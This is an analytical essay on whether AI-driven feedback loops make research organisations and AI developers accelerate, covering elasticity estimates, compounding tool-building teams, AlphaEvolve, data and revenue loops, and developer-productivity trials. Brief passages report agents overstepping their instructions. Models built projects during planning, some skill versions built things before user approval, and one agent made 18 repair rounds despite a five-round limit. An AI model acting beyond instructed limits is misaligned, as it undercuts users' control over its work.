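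With narrow AI, people still do some of the essential research, so only part of each gain in efficiency becomes extra research effort. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort. Growth would then accelerate only if r × 0.5 were greater than 1. Even the highest estimate of r puts this product at only 0.95, so growth would continue but not accelerate. The fraction of each efficiency gain that becomes research effort therefore matters as much as r, and it is much harder to measure.

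### An estimate from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate it from published figures. They start from two trends. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has AI companies' research effort, counting both staff and the chips used for experiments. So it has taken about three times the effort to get three times the efficiency, which corresponds to an r of 1. For progress to keep up this pace without new staff or chips, each tripling of efficiency would have to triple research effort by itself, through the better models it produces.

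The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score of how capable a model is. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. If seven points have to triple research effort, each point has to add roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

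The estimate of how much each point adds is cruder. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% a point. To meet the condition over the same 16 points, the uplift would have needed to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they were getting stronger.

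The data behind this conclusion are weak, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of engineers' own impressions of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true uplift is twofold, each point adds only about 4%. Uplift on engineering tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because faster engineers still have to share the same chips.

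On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the 15% threshold. So the companies could already have crossed the threshold even though their average was below it, although this calculation still uses the inflated fourfold figure.

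The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It depends on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates as high as tenfold for AI development as a whole. If tenfold is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% estimate exceeds it. With the 2.5-fold figure they list for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. Ho and Whitfill's range for r would put the threshold between 8% and 13%.

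Companies could narrow this range by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models for their own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no usable data on spending to run the models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't say what that share was.

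None of these numbers applies directly to the organisation with ten toolmakers. It rents its models, so their scores go up whether or not the toolmakers do anything useful. Output gains from a better rented model are an outside input, and counting them would make the organisation's own loop look much stronger than it is.

### Growth spurts

Even if the total elasticity rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of building a model than with others, and that this will cause growth spurts, or temporary periods of acceleration.

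Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total only to $50.5 million, because by then the step accounts for just 9% of the cost instead of half. The first step has become the bottleneck, and the spurt ends unless AI starts to improve that step too.

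A spurt can also end because a component gets close to its natural limit. If the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic run at 50% efficiency, further improvements can at most double their speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

Some improvements help only when more computing power is available. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much of the past progress in algorithms was of this kind. A developer whose computing power stopped growing might then find excellent methods that it lacked the computing power to use. They also suggest, however, that researchers who knew they were short of computing power might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

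The evaluation organisation METR found a small example of a spurt when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human work held up much better, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point at which they levelled off means little. We would expect this pattern if agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle to find others.

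AI probably helps most where answers are easy to check. Anyone can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, but testing whether a new model design is better may take a long and expensive training run. The director's ten toolmakers are also likely to start with work that is easy to check. A very good first year may therefore show only that they had plenty of such work to speed up.

### Losses and delay

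The growth equation leaves out the losses and delays in the loop that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models, first for a single organisation and then for several that learn from one another. The model's central quantity is a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

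Suppose a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential gain survives. R is then 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. If the organisation gets better at testing and adopting its own tools, so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2 with no change in the AI. Hiring more researchers would leave R unchanged in this model, because they speed up the whole process, including how quickly the easy improvements run out.

R's threshold matches the one for total elasticity, although R looks like k. The model measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps are equal percentage improvements. An R of 0.75 therefore means percentage growth is slowing, but does not by itself imply a ceiling. In the example, the total elasticity is 1 + χa − σ, or 0.5, the value for the column of the earlier table that reached 9 after four periods. If 80% of the gain survives, the total elasticity is 1.4.

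Feedback that is too weak to make progress accelerate can still save years. In one set of simulations, an organisation without feedback takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit of its current approach. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, it takes a little over 21 years. With stronger feedback, where R rises just above 1 for a while and then falls back, it takes about 13. The parameters are illustrative, so only the comparison between the runs is meaningful. R falls back because progress gets harder as the organisation approaches the limit, and this ends the acceleration. A scientific breakthrough that moved the limit could start another period of acceleration.

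When R is above 1, the time an improvement takes to come back as better research limits how fast gains can compound. However many researchers and computers an organisation has, an extra improvement can't multiply by more than R during that delay. (In the paper's terms, its growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of R divided by the delay.) If R is 1.5 and the delay is the six months used in the simulations, an extra improvement of 1% goes round the loop twice in a year and can grow to at most 2.25%. With a three-month delay, it goes round four times and can reach about 5%. With a one-year delay, it can reach only 1.5%.

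When toolmakers need three months to check each new tool, the checking sets this limit. Long training runs limit AI developers in the same way, since a single run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They mention that developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

An organisation that has only just crossed the threshold may see no sign of it. At a k of 1.0006, Fermi's pile needed more than 1,100 rounds to double its radiation, but each round took about a tenth of a second, so the doubling took two minutes. An organisation with an R of 1.0006 and a delay of six months would need almost 580 years for an extra improvement to double.

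## Four ways a gain can return to the organisation

The growth equations apply to any feedback loop. To build one, the director has to choose how each improvement will reach the people working on the next one. It can reach them through better tools, parts that many AI systems share, data that users produce, or money. Each route adds to the total elasticity, but the routes differ greatly in how fast they work and how soon they run out.

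### Tools that build tools

Late in 2025, several small teams of programmers reported that they were getting faster every week. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes how they let AI agents do nearly all the direct work and spent their own time improving the agents' tools, with the help of those same tools. Newman knew of at least three such teams. Sam Schillace, who manages one at Microsoft, calls them compounding teams.

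Much of what they build consists of skills, which are written instructions that an agent reads before a certain kind of task. The programmer Jesse Vincent has a collection called Superpowers, and one of the first skills in it explains how to write skills. Suppose Vincent notices that his agent hides the symptoms of a fault instead of looking for the cause. He describes a better procedure in ordinary language, and the agent writes it up as a skill. The agent then makes up a task that the skill should help with and gives it to a second agent that doesn't have the skill. The second agent should fail. If it succeeds once it has the skill, the skill goes into the collection. Every later session can use it, including sessions that write more skills.

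Vincent had already taught the agent to work this way on ordinary programs, where it writes a failing test before it writes the program. An old skill therefore helps to make new ones.

Schillace's team built a toolkit called Amplifier on the same principle. An engineer describes the steps of thinking through a task, and Amplifier turns the description into a tool. It also searches the records of past sessions for places where someone corrected the agent, so that nobody has to repeat the correction. Paul Payne, an engineer on the team, called the result "a type of exponential productivity".

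Newman reports no measurement that could distinguish exponential growth from a large one-off gain. The test that a skill has to pass shows that an agent can now do a task, but not that the latest skill took less work to make than the one before.

Newman believed the teams had found something real, but he expected it to have limits. As far as he knew, they were all working on small, new projects, while most programmers spend their time on large, old ones. The biggest project the Amplifier team had reported working on was Amplifier itself. The teams also chose tasks that suited their tools. And the people were exceptional, and exceptional people can achieve a lot without AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Newman added that people found the work exhausting, because they had to direct several agents at once and could never settle into a routine, since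 they automated each one as soon as they had it.

### The compounding teams a year later

Superpowers has become very popular. On his personal page, *Jesse Vincent*, Vincent counts more than half a million installations by April 2026. By August, *Superpowers*, the project page of Prime Radiant, the company he founded, listed versions for eleven coding tools and had 271,000 stars, roughly the programmers' equivalent of likes. Newman had suggested watching for teams that adopt a ready-made toolkit instead of building their own, and that has clearly happened. It is much less clear how many of them are getting compounding returns. Even Prime Radiant has only a rough idea of how many people use Superpowers.

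The collection grew only from 14 skills in August to 15 in November, a year after Vincent taught his agent to write them. The count isn't a fair measure of his pace, since he keeps some skills private and Prime Radiant generally turns down new ones from outsiders.

Most of it seems to go into revising skills that already exist, judging by Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026). In September, Prime Radiant rewrote the skill for planning a project. The old version told the agent to write plans for a reader with no context and questionable taste, and some of the newest models followed this instruction so thoroughly that they tried to build the whole project while planning it. The new version tells the agent to write for a capable reader. In the case that prompted the complaint, plans now took a quarter of the time and about a third of the computing, and agents carried them out just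 as well.

Part of the three-quarters saving came from fixing instructions that had suited older models but got in the way of newer ones, so the gain available to reinvest was smaller than the total. Skills lose value as models change, and a team with a large collection has to spend some of its time just keeping it from getting worse.

A rewrite can also fail. In October, Prime Radiant rebuilt the skill that asks users what they want before work starts. Users complained that the new questions were annoying and formulaic, and two more releases followed within four weeks. The table shows results from Prime Radiant's own test conversations, which graders scored without knowing the version.

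| Version | Pointless questions | Found out the user's reason first | Built something before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 34 | 19 of 33 | 0 times |
| Late October | 41 | 28 of 33 | 4 times |
| November | 23 | 33 of 33 | 0 times |

The November version is better than the September one, but the version in between was worse on two of the three measures. Prime Radiant learned this from transcripts of bad sessions that users sent in. Hanson thought Engelbart's laboratory lacked this kind of large outside community. Prime Radiant has one because it gives its tools away.

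More written experience helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment, and long skills can also be cut short. When a conversation gets too long, the coding tool Claude Code shortens it and keeps only the first 20,000 characters of each skill. In one session, an agent lost the rule limiting it to five rounds of repairs and made 18 on a single task. Prime Radiant has since moved the less urgent parts of its long skills into separate files.

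By March 2026, Microsoft's *Amplifier* still described the Amplifier project as a research demonstrator. The team had rebuilt it from scratch and had not yet carried over most of the old features. Brian Krabach made 130 of the 134 changes to its core between October and February, according to *Amplifier Ecosystem Architecture* (2026), a guide for new contributors. The core is deliberately small, and other people may have done more elsewhere, but this heavy reliance on one person fits Newman's suspicion that the people matter as much as the method.

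Newman has since built about 15 tools for his own use. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, he said he had worked hard on skills for a while and was surprised that this had settled down, though he expected it to start again. He would happily let agents write a hundred small programs to investigate a company's data, but not yet the database engine that the company's customers rely on.

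### The price of teaching the tools

Improving tools takes time away from other work. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Kieran Klaassen of the software company Every recommends spending half the time on the product and half on using what went wrong to teach the system.

At that rate, a team has to double its productivity to get back to its old output. If it gets 3% faster every week, this takes about 24 weeks. But if each week's gain is only 95% as large as the last (k = 0.95), the total gain can never exceed 0.03/0.05, or 60%, and the team doesn't break even until it moves some of its time back to the product. After the first few weeks, the two cases would look almost the same.

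Every's method is also easy to copy. After each task, the agent writes notes in a standard format on what it learned, and it consults them when it plans the next task. Will Larson, in *Learning from Every's Compound Engineering*, reports that introducing the method at the card company Imprint took about an hour. He guessed that the makers of coding tools would soon build it into their products, so people would use it without knowing. A rival can't copy the notes as easily, because they describe one company's programs and mistakes.

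### Parts that several systems share

The AI infrastructure built for one project can save work on the next. Imagine that the director's ten toolmakers spend twelve months on their first system, which reads microscope images. They spend nine of those months cleaning the archive of experiments, writing tests and connecting the databases, and only three on the system itself. A second system that can reuse all of that groundwork takes three months. The average time per system falls to 7.5 months after two systems and to 4 after nine, but it can never fall below 3. Reuse alone therefore cuts the time for a new system only once, from twelve months to three. To reduce it further, the shared infrastructure must also speed up work on the system itself, for example by letting the toolmakers test ten designs a day instead of one.

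Uber's platform, Michelangelo, is a well-documented case. *Meet Michelangelo* (Jeremy Hermann and Mike Del Balso, 2017) explains that before 2015 the company's data scientists built models on their own desktop computers with whatever tools they liked. Separate engineering teams then wrote custom software to put each model into use. Michelangelo gave everyone one system for storing data and for training, comparing and running models.

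Its most reusable part was a shared store of features, which are the quantities a model uses to make predictions. A model that estimates when a meal will arrive, for instance, may need the restaurant's average preparation time over the past hour. Once one team has calculated this and keeps it up to date, any other team can use it. By 2017 the store held about 10,000 features. In 2024 Uber reported about 400 active projects on the platform and more than 5,000 models in use.

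These figures show that people used Michelangelo, but they don't measure how much it sped up each new model. Uber also had more engineers, more customers and better outside software by 2024 than in 2017. Thousands of the 5,000 models could make very little difference. A better measure would be the number of working days from idea to tested system on similar projects before and after the platform existed.

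Sharing has drawbacks. Google engineers warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) that a change to any part of a machine learning system can affect every other part. If someone corrects how the store calculates preparation times, every model that learned from the old numbers may get worse, including models whose owners have left. Platforms also go out of date. Uber built Michelangelo mainly for predictions from tables of figures, then reworked it for deep learning from 2019 and for generative AI from 2023.

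Tests may last longer than most shared parts, because a good question with a known answer stays useful when the model changes. Prime Radiant has worked with the programmer Simon Willison on smevals, a small program for running the same tests on different models and instructions. The ten toolmakers could keep a file of every question where a tool gave a researcher a misleading answer, and test each new tool on those questions before anyone else uses it.

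### A faster component and a slightly faster whole

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines shared infrastructure with tools that build tools. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that starts with a working program and an automatic way of scoring it. A Gemini language model proposes changes to the program, the scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only where a computer can do the scoring.

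DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a low-level program, that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the tables into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so no kernel speedup could have saved more than that. A program that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, because 1/1.23 is about 0.81, and 19% of 5% is roughly the 1% saved overall.

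Saving 1% of a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars is valuable, and DeepMind reports that the work took days instead of weeks of experts' time. But the feedback loop is very weak. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 1% rise in efficiency equals about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly a fifteenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For improvement to continue at the same rate, a model better by that amount would have to help find the next 1%. DeepMind itself described the gains as moderate and said they would take months to feed into the next AlphaEvolve.

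AlphaEvolve's other results were of a similar size or had no obvious way to return to Google. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, which Google could use for research or for anything else. Later in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 maths problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several, but better answers in geometry don't usually make model training faster.

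A hundred improvements of 1% would compound to a factor of 2.7, so small gains could still matter if AlphaEvolve kept finding them across the whole of training. We can't tell from the kernel result whether it will. We would need to know how much work each further 1% takes to find, and DeepMind's published results don't include that.

### Data from use

When people use a product, they leave records that the organisation can use to improve it. The better product then attracts more use. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp (2021) analyse this feedback loop in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*. Firms in their model use data to predict what they should do, such as which goods to stock. Better predictions make a firm more profitable, so it produces more, and every sale adds to its data.

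A small firm can benefit from increasing returns at first. Its poor predictions keep sales low, and low sales give it little data to improve its predictions, so a few more sales can break the cycle. But the returns eventually diminish, because a prediction can't be better than perfect. For example, a canteen that throws away 20 of every 100 meals it cooks could sell at most 25% more from the same kitchen if it knew exactly what people would order. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that gathering data, like buying machines, can't sustain growth by itself. They leave open the possibility that data helps people invent things, in which case perfect prediction would no longer be the limit.

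Some of the best evidence on the later stage comes from Amazon, which McKinsey offers as the model of a compounding data asset. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2018) studied the company's weekly forecasts of each product's unit sales. They looked separately at two ways of having more data: a longer history for one product, and more products in the same category.

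Amazon's forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, but by less and less. In theory, the part of the error due to limited history shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so it should be half as large after a year of sales as after three months, and halve again only after four years. With a few exceptions, selling more products in the same category did not improve the forecasts for each product.

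Forecasts did improve over the years even after Bajari and colleagues allowed for the amount of data, probably because Amazon's staff introduced better models. That gain came from research rather than the data loop. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time, and Amazon has an interest in showing that size alone gives it no advantage, but the pattern agrees with the theory. The study covers only sales forecasts, and Amazon's recommendations and advertising may benefit from data in ways that forecasts don't.

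Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2020) ask when a loop of this kind protects a company from competitors, in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*. Their conditions are demanding:

- The data must add a lot of value compared with what the product is worth without it.
- That added value must not level off after a small amount of data.
- The data must stay relevant for a long time.
- Competitors must be unable to buy or collect equivalent data.
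- Competitors must also be unable to copy the improvements that came from the data.

A thermostat that learns when its owner likes the house to be warm fails the second condition. It needs only a few days of data, so Nest, which sold the first one in 2011, soon had capable competitors. Mobileye, which makes systems that warn drivers of collisions, does much better. Its customers want the system to be almost perfect, and Mobileye needed test data from dozens of car makers to reach an accuracy of 99.99%. The last fraction of a per cent is worth a great deal to these customers, so the returns stay high for longer even though few errors remain.

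Hagiu and Wright also ask whether one person's data improves the product for others, and how quickly. A thermostat's data helps only the household that produced it, which makes existing customers reluctant to switch but doesn't attract new ones. If data from one car makes every car safer, each new customer gives the next one more reason to buy. The same question applies to the director's tools. A tool that remembers one researcher's preferences saves that researcher some time, while a record of how the tool misread an experiment can improve it for all 90 researchers.

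An organisation can have many users and still get little data from them. The skills in Superpowers send nothing back to their makers. An optional display feature loads a logo from Prime Radiant's website unless users turn this off. Loading the logo gives the company a rough count of users and the versions they have. To learn what users are building or where a skill went wrong, the company relies on voluntary reports. It asks for a short human-written summary with each report, and it depends on volunteers to test new versions. Collecting everything automatically would give it far more data, but users may not want a company to read their private work.

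The role of data is less clear for AI developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering out bad text before training appears to give a one-off gain, but people can keep making new scored exercises for models to practise on, and AI could help make them. A developer with few users could then run the loop too, because this data doesn't come from customers.

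### Money from better AI

In the fourth and most familiar route, a firm with better AI earns more and spends the money on computing power, data and staff. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing whom Newman describes, runs one or two dozen products mostly on his own and reports over $1 million a year in profit. He uses agents for much more than programming. For a new product, he has an agent invent 10,000 names overnight and check which web addresses are free.

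Liu could put the profit into more AI, but a million dollars a year is only about $2,700 a day, and Newman reports that some of the compounding teams spend thousands of dollars a day running their agents. If Liu worked the way they do, he could spend his whole profit on the tools. Newman expects the price of a given amount of AI work to fall at least tenfold each year, which would help Liu a great deal but would also help his competitors.

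Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model of AI development. The model can describe a whole economy or one firm. For a firm, revenue depends on how capable its AI is, and that revenue pays for the computing used to train new models, run experiments, and run models that help with research. More customers also bring more data.

Including revenue can change whether growth accelerates. In the earlier two-loop example, self-feedback and the capability loop each had a strength of 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so growth slowed down. With revenue included, Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of the capability loop by one minus the strength of self-feedback, which gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The threshold for acceleration is still 1.

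Now assume that a model that is 1% more capable earns 0.6% more revenue, and that 1% more computing for training makes the next model 0.5% more capable. Multiplying these adds 0.3, for a total of 0.97. Revenue also buys computing for experiments. If 1% more of that raises the pace of research by 0.2%, the loop through experiments adds another 0.1:

0.67 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.07

Growth would accelerate, although neither the technical loops nor the revenue loop would be enough alone. These numbers are invented, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the real ones. Another assumption is that a firm with 1% more revenue buys computing power 1% faster, at unchanged prices.

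A small firm can usually do that, but a large one can't for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that owned a tenth of the stock and increased its own holdings tenfold each year would own 30% of the world's chips after one year and 92% after two. Long before that, it would be bidding against every other buyer, and each extra dollar would buy fewer chips.

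Chips also need buildings and electricity, which the developer doesn't control. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to *Economist* figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. The developer has to sell the model, collect the money, order the chips, and wait for a supplier to make them and for a data centre with enough space and power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main estimate partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

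Customers also keep some of the gain. A customer who saves $100 with an AI system may pay $20 for it, and only the $20 can return to the developer. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study's estimate that people get substantially more value from chatbots than the companies earn. Competition between developers lowers prices, which benefits customers but leaves developers with less money to reinvest.

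So far, though, investors have paid for most of AI companies' spending, including research, even as revenue has grown around threefold a year. In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and spent about $7 billion on computing power alone, by an estimate from Epoch AI. Investors pay because of what they expect later models to earn, so a developer can grow faster than its revenue would allow. If investors change their minds, it may have to stop growing while its revenue is still rising. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating better AI as increasing the whole budget, including money from investors, but nobody has good estimates of how large this effect is.

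For a research charity, the gain returns through grants. If the director's tools raise output by 8% and funders respond in proportion, the organisation can eventually hire eight more people. If it keeps a tenth of its staff on tools, those hires add less than one toolmaker. Funders may take two years to respond, and they may instead give the money to a laboratory that has fallen behind.

### Speed, ceiling and ease of copying

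A quick loop can be worth more than a strong one. If a better tool starts helping its makers after three months, it might turn a 1% gain into 1.1%, while reinvested revenue might take two years to turn the same gain into 1.5%. The tool loop can repeat eight times in those two years, turning the 1% gain into 2.1%. This holds only if each round adds as much proportionally as the last, and the record of Superpowers suggests that quick rounds often go into repairs.

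| Route | Time for one round | What limits it | What a rival can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that build tools | Days to weeks | People's judgement, and the upkeep of old tools | The method, within hours; not the notes on local mistakes |
| Shared infrastructure | Months | The work that is different for each system | Published designs and rented software; not years of cleaned records |
| Data from use | Days to years | Errors that are left to remove | Very little, if the data is private and hard to replace |
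| Revenue | A year or more | Customers, investors, chips and electricity | The spending, if it can raise the same money |

The times are rough judgements, except the one for infrastructure, which DeepMind's estimate of months supports. They also depend on the organisation: a company that sells software to millions of people can learn from its data overnight, while a laboratory may wait a year to find out whether a tool's prediction about a vaccine was right.

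A gain is easiest to copy when it is a method that someone can write down. Larson introduced Every's method in an hour, and programmers published OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, within weeks of DeepMind's announcement. Michelangelo took years to build, but some of its builders later founded Tecton, which sold similar software to others. Data can be much harder to copy, but the gains from it also have the clearest limit. An organisation may therefore have to choose between a loop that gives it a brief lead every month and a lasting lead in something that hardly improves any more.

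Progress in one loop can ease these limits in another. A good store of data gives toolmakers better tests, which make it safer to let agents write the next tool, and a useful tool produces more data. But a single slow step can hold back several loops at once. If toolmakers need three months to check whether a tool is reliable, new tools and new shared parts are both delayed, and neither produces data or income in the meantime.

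## From faster tasks to a more capable organisation

A slow step can hold back an organisation's ordinary work as easily as its toolmaking. This is the main threat to the first premise, that AI raises the organisation's output and not only the speed of single tasks. The limit has a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a computer's work. If AI makes a share p of a job s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

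1/(1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a study takes 80 hours, half spent preparing it at a computer and half at the laboratory bench. If AI makes the preparation eight times faster, it takes 5 hours instead of 40. The whole study then takes 45 hours, making it about 1.8 times faster. Doubling the speed of the preparation again would make the study about 1.9 times faster than it was originally. Even instant preparation would leave 40 hours at the bench, so faster preparation alone can at most double the speed of the study.

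For an organisation, 1.8 may be too optimistic. Suppose 45 of the director's 90 researchers prepare studies and the other 45 work at the bench, so that they finish 45 studies a week. With AI, the first group could prepare 360 a week, but the bench would still finish only 45. To raise output 1.8-fold, the director has to move 35 of the preparers to the bench, so that the remaining ten can prepare 80 studies a week and the 80 people at the bench can finish them. The formula assumes that the saved time goes into the rest of the job, which in an organisation requires someone to reassign staff.

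Redesigning the work can also raise the maximum speedup. If a new procedure halves the bench time to 20 hours, a study takes 25 hours and goes 3.2 times faster than it did originally. Without AI, the same procedure would have cut the study from 80 hours to 60, a factor of only 1.3. AI may therefore justify a redesign that wasn't worthwhile before. Researchers could also use the step that AI speeds up more often, for example by preparing five versions of each study and taking only the best to the bench. They would finish no more studies than before, but the studies would be better, which Amdahl's law doesn't measure.

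### Developers who felt faster

Programming is a favourable test of the premise because AI is unusually good at it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects with strict quality standards, and had contributed to their own project for five years on average.

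Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported fault, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Earlier studies often counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase just by writing longer code or splitting one piece of work into several. Defining the tasks in advance avoids this problem.

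The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who saw a description of the trial, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. They regard many of the causes as specific to this setting, where people knew their code extremely well and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. So the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about other workplaces. The gap between perceived and measured time is more worrying, because many organisations judge their tools by asking staff.

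People's impressions have since become much more favourable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. An early look at people's public output suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

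The survey asked about value because gains in value and speed can differ a lot. Someone who makes 20 charts in the time that two used to take is working ten times faster, but if only three of the 20 are worth having, the value of the work has gone up by only half.

### The people and tasks that went missing

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

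| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer whose tasks take 18% less time can do 22% more work, twice the 11% the director needs to make up for the ten toolmakers. A saving of 4% allows only 4% more work. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no speed-up.

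METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. Developers who ran several agents at once often did other work while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

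An experiment can miss most of the gain from AI if developers don't submit the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others, all of equal length. The true saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore thinks that its figures probably understate the gain, though it can't tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports an overall speed-up of 6%, which rises to about 20% when the missing tasks and developers are filled in with deliberately high values. By early 2026 these developers were probably faster with AI than without it, but it isn't clear from the experiment whether the gain was small or large.

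### From lines of code to finished software

Faster developers don't necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to find out how much of the gain in speed reaches users. Developers group related changes to their code into a commit, then send commits to colleagues for review in a pull request. Occasionally they package a project as a release, which other people can install.

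Demirer and colleagues studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work under the developer's supervision; and agents that do a task alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, since someone who appears to avoid AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

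| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| All three kinds added up | +1,630% | +180% | +150% | +50% | +30% |

Developers who use all the tools together produce about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Some of the extra lines are padding, because agents tend to write long-winded code. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, where padding matters much less. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do, which includes reviewing the code, fitting it together and deciding when to release it.

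They fitted a model to the autocomplete results in which each stage combines human effort with the output of the previous stage. More code can replace very little of that human effort. If we put their fitted values back into the model, the 228% rise in code produces about 9% more releases, close to the 10% they observed. An unlimited supply of code would add only another third of a percentage point. These estimates assume that nobody moves from writing code to reviewing it, the same mistake the director made by leaving 45 people at the bench.

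The bottleneck moves as the tools improve. Agents raise the number of pull requests by far more than the model predicts from the extra code, because they help with later stages too. Their work still needs checking. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in Epoch AI's latest test on its own work met the standard for employees.

The release figures deserve some caution. Most developers never publish a release, so the sample is much smaller, and the results differ between products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The total also leaves out any effect of agents working alone, because those agents can't publish releases.

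No one assigned the tools at random, either, and people may adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Even if busy periods caused that entire rise, an effect of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

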